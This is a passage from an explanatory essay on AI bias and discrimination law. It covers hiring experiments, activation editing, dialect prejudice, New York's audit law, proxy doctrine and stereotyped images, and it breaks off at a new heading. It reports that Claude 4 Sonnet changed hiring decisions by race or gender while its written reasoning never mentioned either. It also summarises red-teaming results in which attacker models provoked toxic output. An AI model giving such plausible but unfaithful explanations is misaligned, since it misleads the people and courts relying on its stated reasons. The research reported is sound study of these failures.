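Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Marks, of the AI company Anthropic, studied what happens when a test becomes more like real hiring (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). At first, simple prompts telling models not to discriminate led them to treat Black and white candidates almost identically. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points.

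Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted the most obvious possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates, which an employer could hardly have predicted.

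In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In employment cases, a stated reason that is not credible can be evidence of intent to discriminate, but the model's explanations would look credible to anyone who saw only one version of each CV.

Removing names from CVs does not eliminate bias either. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs, using either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or another university (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the graduates of the Black colleges. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools may have used his Morehouse degree against him. The experiment supports his premise that software can infer race from the college a candidate attended, although the bias ran in the opposite direction.

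Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model itself. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed it descriptions of Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, *u*, along which the model's representations of the two groups differ. They also calculated the midpoint between the groups along that direction, *b*. When the model later reads a CV and produces an activation *v*, the edit replaces it with

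*v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*

Here *v·u* is the activation's position along the race direction. If the white average is at 6 and the Black average at 2, the midpoint is 4, and the edit moves a CV at 5.5 to 4. The part of the activation at right angles to that direction stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer of the model.

In the four open models the researchers edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. The edit also reduced the bias from college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate, synthetic set of texts. Scores on a general test of knowledge dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked the detailed job description that a real recruiter would include.

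A claimant could offer an edited model as a less discriminatory alternative. But editing a model requires access to its internals, which an employer that rents a chatbot doesn't have, so it is unclear how the claimant could argue that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. The employer might also worry that the edit would violate the ban on adjusting test scores by race, but it could answer that the edit moves every applicant to the same point and adds nothing to any group's score.

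### Passing the test and discriminating anyway

Zollo and colleagues support their warning about d-hacking with four demonstrations on fairly small open models. They simulated human recruiters' decisions with another language model, so their figures illustrate what can go wrong but don't estimate how often it does.

The first problem was that the standard metric missed the bias. The researchers generated 250 CVs for a social worker's job, gave each one white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names, and had five models summarise them. They graded the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording reappears. Every model scored nearly the same for all four groups, and Llama-2-7B scored best overall, so a firm following the usual procedure might have chosen it and reported no bias. But when a simulated manager used Llama-2-7B's summaries to decide whom to interview,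 it selected white candidates at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic candidates.

Another model, Qwen-2, wrote summaries of one CV that show how this can happen. The version for "Diego Hernandez" got the better ROUGE score, but it was shorter and less positive than the one for "John Harris", and only Harris got an interview. When Zollo and colleagues compared the models on length, sentiment and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability, a different model, Gemma-2-2B, looked fairer, and its gap in interviews was under 2 points. A firm that had made these comparisons before buying would have found a less discriminatory alternative.

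The results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, depended just as much on procedure. Developers often use a second language model to write the prompts. The researchers tried seven of these attackers, each writing 1,000 questions, to see which of four chatbots would most readily produce toxic text about women. Llama3-8B was the worst when the results from all seven were combined, but a firm using only Mistral-7B as its attacker would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the best.

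The ranking changed again when the researchers placed up to five ordinary exchanges about maths or health before a hostile question about gay people. Gemma-2-9B had seemed safer than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the question came alone, but it behaved worse when the question came mid-conversation.

The last demonstration concerned settings that users can change after release. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, has a control that determines how closely its pictures resemble familiar ones. At a low setting, a classifier rated pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women as about equally sexualised. As the researchers turned the control up, the rating for Latina women rose steeply and the other ratings hardly changed. A developer that tested only the low setting would have missed this disparity.

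In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a problem that comparing groups would not reveal. They had four models write nearly a million CV summaries, with eight versions of each CV that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a final one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The facts and the average tone hardly changed with the name, but occasionally the final sentence changed a lot. For one chief executive's job, an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff", while the same applicant with a Black man's name had experience of "staff management".

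Two of the same four models then scored the applicants out of 10. When they read only the final sentence of the summary, no group did consistently better or worse. But with a cut-off of 6, swapping the name changed the decision in about 9% or 10% of comparisons, compared with 5.6% and 2.9% when the models read the CV itself. With the full summary, the figure was 4.4% for both. Swapping names mostly worsened an existing instability in the wording, since 72% to 88% of the large changes in wording occurred in cases where running the same name again also produced a large change.

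Disparate impact law does little for an applicant who loses out this way, because no protected group is worse off overall. She might have a claim of disparate treatment if she could show that her name made the difference, but she has only one name and sees at most one outcome. As a simple precaution, Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each CV twice and sending it to a person if the two answers differ much.

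### Equal selection or equal errors

Researchers can disagree about the size of the disparity even when they agree on the model, the prompt and the settings, and have complete records of everyone who applied.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group A could do a job well, and 30 of 100 from group B could. A screening model has the same error rates for both groups, passing 80% of the people who could do the job and 20% of those who could not.

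| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 60 | 30 |
| Able, and passed | 48 | 24 |
| Not able, but passed | 8 | 14 |
| Total passed | 56 | 38 |

The pass rates are 56% for group A and 38% for group B, a ratio of 0.68. By the four-fifths rule, this model has an adverse impact on group B, although an able applicant has the same chance of passing in either group.

To close the gap, the employer would have to pass 18 more people from group B. Only six able applicants in group B have not already passed, so at least 12 of the 18 would be unable to do the job. If the 18 included all six, the two groups would have equal selection rates but different error rates. The model would pass all the able applicants in group B but only 80% in group A, and it would pass 37% of the applicants who cannot do the job in group B but only 20% in group A.

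The same thing happens with other numbers. A group's pass rate is *p × t + (1 − p) × f*, where *p* is the share of the group who are able, *t* the share of able people who pass, and *f* the share of the rest who pass. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their pass rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by *t − f*. In the example, that is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have the same share of able applicants, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the test is useless because able applicants are no more likely to pass than the rest.

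US law starts with selection rates, so the claimant in this example can show a disparity. The employer would then present the equal error rates as evidence that the test is job-related. The conflict between the two measures returns at the third step, when a court considers alternatives. Another model might narrow the gap in selection rates but widen the gap in error rates, and the statute doesn't specify which gap counts.

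The figures of 60 and 30 are also suspect. No employer knows how the people it rejected would have performed, and ratings of the people it hired may reflect their managers' prejudices. At Duke Power, judging ability by high school diplomas would have made white workers appear much more able than Black workers, though having a diploma had very little to do with whether someone could do the work. A court should ask how the employer decided who was able before it accepts equal error rates as a defence.

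### New York City's audit law

New York City chose one measure of bias and required employers to publish it. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless they commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Navigating New York City's Law on Use of AI in Hiring* (2023). The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

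The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, so it could reveal a penalty that falls only on Black men. It leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing. The auditor calculates how often each group is selected, or how often its members score above the median, and divides that rate by the highest group's rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same calculation, but this law sets no minimum ratio. It lets an employer keep using the tool even after publishing a very low ratio, though a rejected applicant could use the figure in a Title VII claim.

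The audit compares groups of applicants rather than identical CVs with different names, so it can detect a model that marks down career breaks, which a name-swapping test would miss. It can't show why a gap exists or whether the employer can justify it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early months, calls these audits disparate impact studies because they measure only that kind of bias.

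Students who checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software falls within the law's definition, and outsiders can't see the software. The city agency that enforces the law had identified one problem among 32 companies, but the State Comptroller's December 2025 review found at least 17 potential breaches in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting,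 which carries out bias audits.

The law covers only tools that replace human discretion or "substantially assist" it, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. Wilson and Caliskan object that firms can easily avoid an audit by saying that a person makes the decision alongside the software. Human review may not remove the bias. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates of different races. They showed little bias on their own, but when a simulated AI system gave them biased recommendations, their choices became biased in the same direction.

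The definition also fits general-purpose models badly. It covers software that produces a score, a classification or a recommendation. A manager who asks a chatbot for the best five of 40 CVs gets a recommendation, but if she writes a new prompt each time, an auditor has no fixed tool to examine. If she asks only for summaries, the law probably doesn't apply, even when she chooses whom to interview based on their wording.

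## Judging people by dialect: proxies no one chose

People checking a model for racial bias are likely to think of names, but fewer think to test grammar, which can also reveal race. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent rules. In "they be late", for example, "be" means that they are usually late. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by this dialect when nobody mentions race.

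### The same tweet in two dialects

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be". Instead of having the model write an answer, they looked up the probability it gave to various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective *x* is

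*q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)]*

where the sum runs over all *n* pairs of tweets. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, that pair adds log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means that the model associates the word more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested tweets that were not translations of each other, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things too. They report the two sets of results together.

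The study covered 12 models, ranging from versions of GPT-2 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, all now old. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which American students chose words to describe ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which students had chosen for Black Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the prompt explicitly named Black people, the models produced far more favorable adjectives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive ones, such as "brilliant", for the named group and only negative ones for the dialect.

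Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and text containing random errors to test whether the models responded negatively to any departure from standard English. They concluded that this could not adequately explain the results.

The researchers then replaced the adjectives with occupations. The jobs most associated with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, and the least associated included psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

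In a mock trial, the only evidence the models received was a tweet by the defendant, unrelated to any crime. They favoured conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. These percentages include tweets that were not translated between the dialects, so differences in content may explain part of the gaps. No court would decide a case this way, and the experiment does not show how often a real system would err.

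### Training that fixed only the open prejudice

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives each model associated with Black people and with speakers of the dialect, on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people. It moved only from −1.15 to −1.03 for the dialect, a change that chance could explain. Feedback training therefore widened the gap between open and hidden prejudice by reducing open prejudice, without measurably worsening hidden prejudice. Larger models showed more hidden prejudice, although they were better at processing the dialect.

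Hofmann and colleagues suggest the reason is that the people who filter training data and rate answers recognise open racism and remove it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a similar split using single words. They asked Llama 3 directly whether it agreed that "black" was related to "revolver". In a separate task, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training cut the rate of biased answers to the direct question from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised it on the matching task from 64.1% to 91.4%. The researchers examined the activations of a smaller version and found that the trained model tended to process "black" as a colour, which may have left its safeguards against racism inactive. Inserting activations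 that clearly referred to race reduced the bias, whereas Karvonen and Marks had reduced hiring bias by removing such information. The matching task is an imperfect test, because a model that takes "black" to mean a colour may not be expressing a view about race. When Sun and colleagues used racially distinctive names instead, the rate fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random matching.

### Results from newer models

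The largest replication is Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). He asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the writers of short texts. He changed the writer's name in one experiment and the dialect in the other. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

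| Question about the writer | Black instead of white name | African American instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated writers as less hireable when they used the dialect but slightly more hireable when they had Black names. A developer or employer who tested only names would have concluded that these models were fair to Black applicants, or even favoured them. Törnberg thinks developers corrected the bias that auditors could easily see.

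The answers about professional tone could be prejudice or a fair report of how employers see informal grammar, but that defence doesn't work for all the questions. Llama 4 Maverick's answers never identified the writers of the standard texts as having been in prison, but did so for 22% of the same texts in dialect. The gaps may be larger than in ordinary use, since Törnberg wrote the dialect versions himself by applying a list of nine features to only 15 introductions and 20 messages. Hofmann and colleagues had found that stereotypes grew stronger the more such features a text contained.

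Other replications found smaller or less consistent effects. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the original tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most differences in ratings were small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, most of these differences grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, where employers often ask a model to rank applicants against one another.

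Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, but that study named a race without showing any dialect, while this experiment both named the dialect and showed it.

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) only partly reproduced the original result. Llama 3 associated both the most flattering and the most insulting adjectives with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. It linked African American English to less prestigious jobs when the tweets in the two dialects were not translations of each other. The researchers then trained the model with three feedback methods, but none changed its hidden associations much.

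Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on housing, asking what a tenant, neighbour or roommate would be like. They added Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use. African American English and Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives, but only modestly more than a meaningless change such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". Some opposites both became more likely, such as "loud" and "quiet" for Pidgin speakers, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The models associated fewer negative adjectives with Nigerian Standard English than with American standard English.

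Recent models therefore still treat the dialect differently, but the size of the penalty depends heavily on the question. In Törnberg's experiment, the penalty was largest for professional tone and education. For hireability, the question closest to what an employer's screening tool decides, it was less than half as large, but still about 30 points.

### How a proxy arises

Nobody at these companies decided to rate people lower for saying "they be late". Hofmann and colleagues trace the association to web text, which includes parodies of Black speech. Abdullah and Orji suggest that unfamiliarity also contributes. The dialects their models predicted least well received the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92, though the study compared only four varieties.

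A model can also learn a proxy from records of past decisions. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model has no information about race but learns that customers of certain shops and banks default more often. Where people shop and bank predicts default partly because of segregation and differences in inherited wealth.

Deleting race doesn't help much. To see why, suppose a firm's managers hired 50% of their white applicants and 30% of their Black applicants, and paid no attention to dialect.

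| Past applicants | Number | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| White, standard English | 950 | 475 |
| White, dialect | 50 | 25 |
| Black, standard English | 400 | 120 |
| Black, dialect | 600 | 180 |

The firm deletes race and trains a model on the rest of the data. In that data, managers hired 205 of the 650 people who used the dialect, or 32%, and 595 of the 1,350 who did not, or 44%. The model therefore learns to mark applicants down for the dialect, although no manager did. Its average prediction is 37% for Black applicants and 43% for white ones, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 7. Other features associated with race, such as postcode and college, would widen it again somewhat. The few white applicants who use the dialect are now marked down too. If the firm had left race in the training data, the model could have learned that dialect made no difference within either group.

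Banks and colleagues distinguish three easily confused cases. A model may produce unequal outcomes, as when it requires a nursing licence that fewer people in one group hold. It may produce them through a proxy, as this one does with dialect. Or a person may notice the gap and choose a different model to reduce it. A human being takes race into account only in the third case, and its legality is the most doubtful of the three in the United States, as the dispute over Colorado's law shows.

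### Is dialect race, national origin or neither?

No US discrimination statute lists dialect. The EEOC's guidelines on national origin cover people with the "linguistic characteristics" of a national group, a description that fits speakers of Nigerian Pidgin. In Abdullah and Orji's test of neighbours, "foreign" rose more than any other adjective for Pidgin speakers. But African American English developed in the United States, so race is the more natural category for its speakers.

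Courts may not accept that. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that Title VII protects racial traits that people cannot change, but not cultural practices. It let an employer withdraw a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut her dreadlocks. An employer could argue that dialect can be changed too, since many people switch dialects depending on whom they are talking to. A claimant would answer that people learn their first dialect as small children and that listeners use it to identify race. Abdullah and Orji cite an experiment in which one man phoned the same landlords in three dialects and got fewer appointments in mostly white areas when he used African American or Chicano English.

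Specific statutes can cover dialect more easily. In 1979 a federal judge applied a law on language barriers in education and ordered the schools of Ann Arbor, Michigan, to take account of Black English when teaching children to read.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 350 Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects and found that the models shared common prejudices about the writers. A job applicant rejected because of such a prejudice would struggle to show under EU law that speakers of the dialect are an ethnic group. The Court of Justice said in *CHEZ* (2015) that ethnic groups share features such as nationality, religion, language and culture, but added in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a single feature, in that case country of birth, is not enough. In 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart held that East Germans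 are not an ethnic group, in a case brought by a woman whose CV came back with "Ossi", a nickname for East Germans, and a minus sign written on it.

### Proxies and intent

A claimant who can show disparate treatment does not need statistics about other applicants. Whether using a proxy counts as disparate treatment depends on what a proxy is, and Michael Tschantz found in *What Is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) that writers define it differently. Some definitions require only a statistical association with the protected attribute, some require a causal effect, and others require an intention to discriminate.

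US law on disparate treatment comes closest to requiring intention. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had allegedly fired a 62-year-old man to stop him qualifying for a pension. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, even though years of service tend to rise with age. It would have been age discrimination if the company had assumed that employees close to a pension were old and fired them for that reason. Likewise, an employer who rejects "people who talk like that" because he takes them to be Black discriminates by race. But if software marks down the dialect without his knowledge, he has made no such assumption.

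The Supreme Court took a similar approach to language in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991). A prosecutor had excluded Spanish-speaking jurors, saying he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Court accepted this as a race-neutral reason, although the leading opinion conceded that it "might well result in the disproportionate removal of prospective Latino jurors". Justice O'Connor went further, writing that a criterion is not racial "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it is. The leading opinion left open whether courts could treat language as a surrogate for race in some communities, and said they could find a policy of excluding everyone who speaks a particular language to be a pretext for racial discrimination.

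*Hernandez* concerned the Constitution, which binds governments, but Banks and colleagues conclude from it that courts would probably not treat a model's reconstruction of race as a racial classification. The argument for that view is that the model gives a white applicant and a Black applicant the same score if they submit the same sentences. The argument against it is that the model may have learned to penalise those sentences because of who usually writes them. Courts that look for a human motive will have trouble taking this into account.

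European courts ask how closely the criterion is tied to the protected attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason. Later judgments apply the same reasoning to other criteria that are inseparable from a protected attribute. Speaking African American English would not meet this test, because many Black people don't speak it and some people who aren't Black do.

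Using a looser proxy can still be direct discrimination if ethnic origin was the reason for choosing it. In *CHEZ*, an electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and at about head height elsewhere. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider, among other things, whether the company had acted on stereotypes about Roma. A company that didn't know its software penalised a dialect would more likely face a claim of indirect discrimination, which it could try to justify.

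### Proving disparate impact

Disparate impact law does not require dialect itself to be a protected attribute. A claimant can argue that a penalty for dialect falls mainly on Black applicants. This is difficult to show because the law compares Black applicants as a whole with white applicants, and many Black applicants write their applications in standard English.

Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants who write in standard English and 30% of those who write in a dialect. If one in ten Black applicants uses the dialect and no white applicants do, the model approves 57% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold. It would fall below 0.8 only if more than 40% of Black applicants used the dialect, so a severe penalty can go undetected when it affects a smaller share of the group.

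*Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that disparate impact doctrine has no target in a generative model. A court could strike out Duke Power's diploma rule, but a generative model has no separate rule about dialect that anyone could find and remove. This conclusion is too strong for Title VII, which lets a court treat a whole process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. The employer's decision to use the model is also easy to identify. The argument is stronger when the claimant has to propose a less discriminatory alternative. When Kondapally and colleagues retrained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, the gap narrowed on some traits but widened on others.

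The employer's justification would depend on the job. A publisher can fairly test copy-editors on standard English, but a warehouse would struggle to justify requiring it of forklift drivers. In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), an appeals court allowed the city to reject a Filipino applicant over his accent, but only because the job involved constantly answering questions from the public. A general-purpose model asked only for "the best candidates" may judge forklift drivers by the same standard of English as copy-editors.

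### Groups that match no listed attribute

Some groups that models create have no clear connection to a protected attribute. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022), by Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, discusses people sorted by web browser, apartment number, or more complex combinations of data. If older people tend to keep the browser that came with their computer, a firm that rejects its users may be discriminating indirectly by age. If browser choice doesn't correlate with any protected attribute, the EU directives and Title VII don't protect the people rejected.

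Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that such sorting can still be unfair, for instance by reinforcing social inequality. An insurer that charges more to people with an apartment number may be charging more to people who cannot afford a house, and the EU directives don't protect people from discrimination for being poor. The people affected also have little chance to object or adapt, since they don't know that their apartment number raised the price.

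The main objection is that these groups lack the history that led legislators to protect race and sex. A Black worker whom Duke Power kept in the Labor Department could expect similar treatment from schools, landlords and other employers. People who use an unusual browser have suffered nothing comparable, and few of them think of themselves as a group. Every selection method also disadvantages somebody. If any disadvantaged group could demand a justification, employers would have to defend every choice, and courts would have less time for people with stronger claims.

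But history cannot be the whole test. Congress banned age discrimination at work in 1967, although the Supreme Court later said in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976) that older people had not experienced the same history of purposeful unequal treatment as racial minorities. Congress protected age largely because employers relied on false assumptions about what older workers could do. A model's inferences about people who use a particular browser could be just as false.

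General-purpose models also weaken the argument that a person rejected for a trivial reason can apply elsewhere. If 20 firms judge independently and each gives an applicant a 10% chance of an interview, she has an 88% chance of getting at least one. If all 20 use the same model in the same way, and it marks down something in her CV, she may get none. Firms that write different prompts will get more varied answers, so the danger is greatest where many firms buy the same finished product.

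A group defined by a combination of hundreds of features is harder still to protect. Its members have no common name and cannot find one another, and the group may disappear when the developer updates the model. Article 14's list of protected grounds is open, but the European Court of Human Rights generally requires a difference in treatment based on an "identifiable characteristic", and a combination of several hundred weak signals may not count as one.

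## Stereotyped images and hateful text: harm without a decision

Xiang (2024), in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, notes that most research on bias in generative models concerns representational harms, which US discrimination law generally does not reach. An example is an image generator that produces an elderly white man when a teacher asks for a picture of a judge. There is no applicant in that case, whereas a job applicant whom a model marks down for her dialect could lose an interview.

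### What image generators draw

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri et al., 2022) tested an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion by requesting "a photo of the face of" various people, 100 times for each description. "A thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown men with beards. The model also exaggerated existing racial and gender imbalances in occupations. It drew 99% of software developers as white, when 56% of American developers were, and every flight attendant as a woman, when women held only a slight majority of those jobs. Rewording the prompt did not reliably remove the stereotypes. "An Ethiopian man and his car" produced an image of poverty, and the model sometimes still showed poverty when the prompt said the person was wealthy.

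Later versions of Stable Diffusion have not improved steadily. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs with four versions of the model, the latest from 2024, and used software to classify each face as a man's or a woman's. Men made up 77% of the pictures from the oldest version, 81% from a later one (SDXL), and 70% from the newest. The table compares the actual share of women in some of these jobs with the lowest and highest shares in the four versions' pictures.

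| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% |
| Teacher | 74% | 17–55% |
| Social worker | 82% | 20–55% |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% |

These models drew more men than women even as hair stylists, so they did not simply exaggerate stereotypes. Errors by the classifier could explain some of this, because its makers trained it mainly on real photographs. One of the researchers checked only 50 of the generated images by eye and agreed with the classifier on 48.

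*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used the same software on two newer commercial models and found that only one drew mostly men. Balestri asked each model 1,600 times for "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 94% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71% of the time. The OpenAI model's results varied greatly with small changes in wording. It drew a man in 99% of its pictures of "a human being", but a woman in 73% of its pictures of "someone". The software classified 96% of all the faces as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black or Asian.

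Counting men and women also doesn't show how a model portrays them. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias in Generative AI* that three earlier image generators drew women as younger and smiling more, and men as older, with neutral or angry expressions. A generator could draw as many female managers as male ones and still make the men look more authoritative.

### Kinds of representational harm

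*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) collects the types of representational harm that researchers usually list. One type is stereotyping, as with the bearded terrorist. Another is demeaning output, which includes insults and degrading labels, as when Google's photo software tagged two Black people as gorillas in 2015. A third is erasure, which means leaving a group out, as the Stable Diffusion models nearly did with female scientists.

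Essentialism (treating a group as if all its members shared a fixed nature) is harder to spot. Xiang asked Stable Diffusion for a "judge" and got a stern man in a black robe and white wig. When she asked for an "East Asian female judge", the model also changed the robe to white, gave the judge make-up, jewellery and a smile, and replaced the courtroom's columns with what looked like sliding doors. Specifying an American judge in a Western courtroom only partly reversed these changes.

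Chien and Danks object that most of this research describes outputs, or the behaviour expected to follow from them, without showing how the outputs lead to the behaviour. People who see a stereotype may reject it, because they can reason about it and have their own experience. An unflattering association can also be accurate. If a model describes less-educated people as worse credit risks, this may be true, and useful to a government planning how to help them.

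Chien and Danks propose to define representational harm by changes in what people think and feel. In one of their examples, they asked ChatGPT for famous football stars, and the players they reproduce from its list are all men. They would ask whether a girl who reads such a list becomes less inclined to play. Existing psychological questionnaires on self-esteem, stress and feelings of inadequacy could help answer that. But few users would fill one in after every chat, and those who did might not be typical, so Chien and Danks expect that companies would often have to infer the harm from behaviour instead.

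### Do the pictures change what people believe?

A few experiments have measured effects on viewers. In 2015 Kay, Matuszek and Munson showed people image-search results for various occupations and varied the share of women in them. This slightly shifted people's estimates of how many women did the job. Guilbeault and colleagues, in *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), found that people who looked up occupations through images had stronger gender associations afterwards than people who looked them up through text.

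In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested whether AI-generated pictures change people's judgements. Participants chose which of several people was most likely to be a financial manager, then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men, and chose again. White men's share of the choices rose from about 32% to 38%. It did not rise significantly in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

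*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that participants in a hiring exercise who had seen AI-generated faces rated real candidates lower than participants who had seen only real faces. Raters gave the generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and photographs of real people 2.99. The experiment concerned beauty rather than race or sex, but it suggests how a picture can affect a person who does not appear in it.

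There is some evidence that generated images influence beliefs, at least briefly in an experiment. That evidence would be very hard to use in a discrimination claim. A woman turned down for a financial manager job cannot show that the interviewer had seen such images, let alone that they changed the decision.

### Gemini's diverse Nazis and the order on "woke AI"

In February 2024, Google's Gemini made the opposite mistake. Users who asked for pictures of the US Founding Fathers, a pope or Nazi soldiers got images of people of various races. Google had tried to make Gemini show a range of people, and hidden text specifying different genders and ethnicities was added to users' requests. This is a reasonable correction when the request leaves the person's identity open, as a request for a judge does, but it falsifies history when someone asks for a German soldier of 1943. Google apologised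 and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem.

Instructions to avoid stereotypes could still overshoot a year later. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that when Google's Imagen 4 was asked for ten pictures of a chief executive, all ten showed white people. With a prompt designed to reduce bias, none did, and the share of women rose from 50% to 90%. The same kind of prompt left 60% of the chief executives white in another model, FLUX.1-dev. Ten pictures are too few to give precise percentages, but a developer can't assume that one instruction will have the same effect on every model.

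President Trump cited historical images like Gemini's among his reasons for an executive order he signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Federal agencies may buy a language model only if it meets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing the model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms.

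This is a procurement rule. It doesn't ban any output or give anyone a right to sue, although a developer that sells the same model to all its customers may change it for all of them to comply. In principle, the "truth-seeking" requirement could also count against a model that depicts nearly all scientists as men, since almost half of American scientists are women. But the order's examples all concern attempts at diversity or inclusion, and it doesn't mention the antisemitic posts that xAI's chatbot Grok had published two weeks earlier.

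### When a statement alone breaks the law

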